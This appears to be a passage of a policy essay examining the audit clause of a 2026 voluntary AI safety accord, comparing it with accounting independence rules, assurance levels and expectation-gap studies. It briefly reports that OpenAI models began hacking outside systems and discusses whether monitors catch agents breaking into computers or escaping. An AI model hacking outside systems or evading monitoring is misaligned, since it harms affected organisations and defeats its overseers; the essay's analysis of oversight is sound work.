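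News reports differ on how firm these promises are. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a story from the news agency ANI, says companies "must" do these things, while Mascellino writes that they "should". In an ISO standard, that would be the difference between a requirement and advice. It matters less here because the accord is voluntary and the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

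The phrase "as intended" matters more, because it makes the company's own intentions the criterion. The outsider assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Suppose a developer intends its staff to review one in every thousand actions that its AI agents take. An auditor who confirms that they do can give a clean report, even if one in a thousand is far too few to catch an agent breaking into another company's computers. Auditors normally distinguish between the design of a control and its operation, and this clause covers only operation. A demanding auditor could still object that this monitoring is not "robust", but that objection would rely on the vaguest word in the first layer.

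Some reports of the accord suggest a broader check than this. Webindia123 describes the signatories' claim that the four layers will give the public confidence in how "the technology" is operating, which covers more than the controls. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The summary above Duball's article, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists "independent auditing standards" among the pact's contents, although the companies agreed only to hold audits and to meet about standards later. Three news stories are a small sample, and journalists have to shorten things, but they are professional readers and were summarising a one-page document.

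### Deadlines before criteria

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on some, which are reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding".

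The dates make part of the promise easy to verify. Two assessors would nearly always agree on whether a company had signed a contract with an auditor by 31 December. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the company's minimum standards are not due until a month after the hiring. A company could therefore meet the deadline with an auditor who has examined nothing and doesn't yet know which standards to check the controls against.

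### How two very different audits could both qualify

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, made the most detailed criticism of the audit clause. Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment with "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". The invented pair below includes two of the problems Desai describes: an assessor that helped design the controls and a scope that leaves out major risks.

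| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A firm with no other business with the developer | The firm that designed the developer's monitoring system |
| What they check | Controls on public and internal use | The filter on the public chatbot |
| What they can see | Logs, staff and live systems | Documents that the developer selects |
| Who receives bad news | The board committee, in the assessor's words | A product manager, who can ask for changes before the board sees it |

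Both developers could announce that "an independent external auditor has assessed our safety controls". A strict reader would say the second developer's assessor is not independent because it is checking its own work, while a lenient reader could reply that it is a separate company with its own owners. The accord provides no way to decide between these readings. Desai also worries that customers could mistake narrow findings for a broad endorsement of the system.

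Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would benefit if companies had to hire accredited assessors. That calls for caution about the remedy, but less about the diagnosis, which anyone can check against the wording. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary tagged with the name of another assessment firm, A-LIGN, argues that careful auditors need rules because careless ones can undercut them. If customers can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, a developer has little reason to pay for the thorough one.

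Critics who don't sell audits worry less about definitions than about consequences. Two weeks before the accord, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that outside evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Bogen wanted measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix problems and a clear division of responsibility. After the signing, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

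### The signatories' answer

The executives mostly presented the accord as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. He said separately that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord allows for later laws or regulations, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and best practices.

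There is a reasonable case for starting with loose wording. No established profession audits frontier models, and many of the people who understand these systems have worked for the companies that build them, so a strict rule against past connections might leave few qualified assessors. Six competitors were also more likely to sign one general page in September than a detailed code. These reasons help explain the missing definitions, but they are a weaker excuse for missing disclosure. A company that hires an assessor in December could easily publish the scope of the work and any other business it has with the assessor.

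Several signatories have supported measures that go further than the accord. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. OpenAI backed a bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to let in outside evaluators. Amodei proposed giving such evaluators "employee-like access", and Elon Musk suggested that rival companies test one another's models.

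These proposals would give the outsiders different relationships with the developer. An evaluator with employee-like access would see far more than one who sends prompts from outside, but might come to identify with the developer's staff. A competitor would have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to exaggerate them, but it might also be lenient with a rival that will later test the competitor's own model. All of these evaluators are "external", and the accord doesn't specify which would be "independent".

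### How accountants define independence

Financial auditors have had to answer that question in detail. Under the rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an auditor should not share an interest with the client or have one that conflicts with the client's. The auditor should not check its own work, act as the client's manager or employee, or advocate for the client. The overall test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement.

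That test is about as vague as "appropriate", so specific prohibitions supplement it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts in its accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars a public company's auditor from also selling it bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and several other services. The partner in charge of the audit must hand it over to another partner after five years. If someone who worked on the audit joins the client as chief executive or chief financial officer, the firm generally has to wait a year before auditing that client again.

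The client still pays the auditor, but Sarbanes-Oxley requires a committee of independent directors to hire and oversee the auditor, which reduces the influence of the managers whose accounts the auditor checks. The accord's fourth layer is similar in that the board committee receives the outside assessor's reports, but it doesn't give that committee the job of choosing the assessor.

These rules would not count a firm that designed the second developer's monitoring system as an independent auditor of it, because the firm would be auditing its own work. New York City's rules for bias audits also exclude such auditors, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets separate rules for certifiers of AI management systems.

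Rules written for accountants would still not cover some pressures on AI evaluators. A small research group might take no money from a developer but depend on it for early access to new models. If the group could lose that access over a harsh report, it has a reason to soften the report. An AI rule would need to cover access as well as money, for example by requiring the developer to promise access for several releases in advance.

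Independence matters most when someone at the company does not want to hear the result. Basu recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team, the accord's second layer, can face this problem however skilled it is. An outside assessor could face it too if the same executives can narrow its scope or replace it.

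### Limited and reasonable assurance

An independent auditor may do a lot of work or only a little. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, each with its own form of conclusion. ISAE 3000, the main international standard for checking things other than historical accounts, uses both. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states a positive opinion. Limited assurance involves less work, and the auditor reports only having found nothing to suggest a material error.

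The table shows how this could work for a developer whose staff are supposed to review every alert from its monitoring system. The numbers are invented, since ISAE 3000 doesn't set sample sizes.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Interview staff, read the procedure and check 10 alerts | Check 60 alerts and stage forbidden actions to see whether the system raises one |
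| Conclusion | "Nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that staff leave alerts unreviewed | "In our opinion", staff reviewed alerts as the procedure requires |

If staff ignored one alert in ten, a random sample of 10 alerts would contain no ignored alert about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). For a sample of 60, the chance is about 0.2%. The staged actions address the risk that some dangerous actions never raise an alert, which an auditor cannot detect by checking alerts, however many.

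The negative wording is accurate, but it sounds stronger than it is. An auditor could also write "Nothing has come to our attention" after looking at very little. To guard against this, ISAE 3000 requires limited assurance to be "meaningful", which it explains as raising users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". Auditors can disagree about what meets that threshold, and limited assurance covers a wide range of effort. Reasonable assurance also depends on professional judgement. But an auditor using these labels must at least choose one and describe the work behind it.

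The accord mentions neither limited nor reasonable assurance. It also allows an "evaluator" instead of an auditor. Evaluators of AI models typically measure what a model can do or how easily its safeguards fail, and may not judge the results against fixed criteria. A company could satisfy the third layer with a limited-assurance report, a reasonable-assurance report or a set of test results, and a reader of the announcement would not know which it had used.

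### What readers think an audit covers

People misunderstand financial audits even though the reports use fixed wording. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied the "expectation gap" between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors do. Many people assume, for example, that a clean audit report means the company is financially healthy or that the auditor searched for every fraud.

Porter (1993), in *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap*, used a survey in New Zealand to divide the gap into three parts. About 16% came from auditors failing to do what existing standards required, 50% from duties that the public could reasonably expect but the standards did not include, and 34% from unreasonable expectations. The shares depend on what counts as "reasonable", but they suggest that better standards could close a large part of the gap, though not all of it.

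*Assurance of Sustainability Reports* (2009), by Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart, tested whether readers notice the level of assurance. MBA students received company reports on social and environmental performance with different assurance statements attached. Having any assurance made the information seem more reliable, but the level of assurance had no significant effect on its own. The students did place more confidence in reasonable assurance when it came from a leading accounting firm rather than a specialist consultant. Readers may therefore overlook the level of assurance, which matters a great deal to auditors, unless it comes from a firm they know.

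Longer explanations do not necessarily help. *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (Gold, Gronewold and Pott, 2012) compared German readers who saw a full audit report, including its explanation of auditors' and managers' responsibilities, with readers who saw only the opinion. The explanation did not narrow the gap over auditors' responsibilities. The comparison resembles the test proposed at the start for claims about readers, in which a second group sees the same statement with its conditions attached. Short wording doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the misunderstanding here. The word "audit", or an auditor's signature, may influence readers' beliefs more than the surrounding paragraphs do.

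None of these studies involved AI, and readers of AI audits may behave differently. People bring existing assumptions to financial audits because such audits are familiar, but few people have seen an audit report on a frontier model. They may borrow their assumptions from accounting, and "independent auditor" would then suggest rules that the accord does not contain. Researchers could easily test this by showing officials and corporate buyers the third layer's wording and asking what they think the auditor had to examine.

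### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a scale designed for AI companies. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from audits of particular systems within a fixed period to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. In outline, they work like this:

| Level | What the auditor needs | What the auditor can conclude |
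|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fixed period with particular systems, and limited access | Whether the company's claims about those systems survive some outside testing |
| 2 | More non-public information, and a look at the company's practices as well as its models | How well the company manages risk more broadly, with less reliance on its word |
| 3 | Deeper and more lasting access, with independent checks on what the company supplies | That the company is unlikely to be hiding something important |
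| 4 | Continuous verification designed to resist deception | Enough for an international agreement between parties that distrust each other |

The accounting labels "limited" and "reasonable" assurance mostly reflect how much evidence the auditor gathered. The levels on this scale improve on them by also reflecting how far the auditor has to trust the company. This matters for AI because a developer controls the model, the logs and often the computers on which an outsider runs tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 would need new technical methods.

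As an example of current practice, Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours attacking Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards without finding a critical jailbreak. This was a short examination of one system, and Anthropic's account does not describe a review of the company's wider practices or a check on the information it gave the testers. The exercise therefore belongs at level 1 at most, and perhaps below it, since it tested one group of safeguards rather than the company's safety claims as a whole. The result supports a statement such as "skilled testers did not find a critical jailbreak in 74 hours", but the claim that "an auditor has confirmed that Anthropic manages cyber risk well" would need at least a level 2 audit.

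Yet the same exercise could plausibly satisfy the accord, because Trajectory Labs is an outside firm, the safeguards are a control, and the test examined whether they worked. A company that went as far as level 2 would also satisfy the accord's sentence. If the six companies stated the level they had bought, readers could tell these cases apart. An assessor would still have to judge how much access counts as "deeper" or "limited".

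### Who would write the rules

Accountants have begun to adapt their tools. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC, a start-up that works on insurance for AI agents, have announced a joint offering, which Desai calls promising. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy, with certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The certification includes technical testing, which assessors repeat every quarter because the risks change.

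The combination helps because an accountant can check whether a company follows its procedures without knowing how to attack an agent, while a tester may know how to attack an agent but not how to check procedures. An insurer also has a reason to care whether the tests predict losses. But the offering covers agents that businesses sell or use, and doesn't establish whether a frontier developer would notice its own model escaping. Buyers also need to check which type of SOC 2 report they are getting, because a "type 1" report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a "type 2" report also covers how they operated over a period. Desai cautions that better methods cannot guarantee credible results unless the assessors are competent and independent.

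*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent board to deal with these questions. It argues that writing more audit standards can do harm if they are inconsistent and people ignore them, particularly when the technology changes quickly. The board would instead develop and keep revising audit methods, drawing on experience in fields such as aviation and nuclear energy. For the accord, such a board could define "independent", set minimum access for each level of assurance and withdraw tests once developers have learned to pass them.

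The body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing in September would test models, whereas a standards board would set rules for whoever does the testing. The accord leaves those rules to the companies' own meetings, so the firms that need auditing would help decide what an audit is. The companies have unmatched expertise, but the history of accounting is a warning about leaving such rules to insiders. Until 2002 the AICPA, the accountants' own institute, wrote the standards for auditing American public companies. After Enron, Congress gave that power to a new board, supervised by the SEC, that also inspects audit firms.

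No comparable board for AI is likely to exist by 31 December. The first auditors under the accord will probably have to negotiate their scope, access and level of assurance with the companies that hire them.
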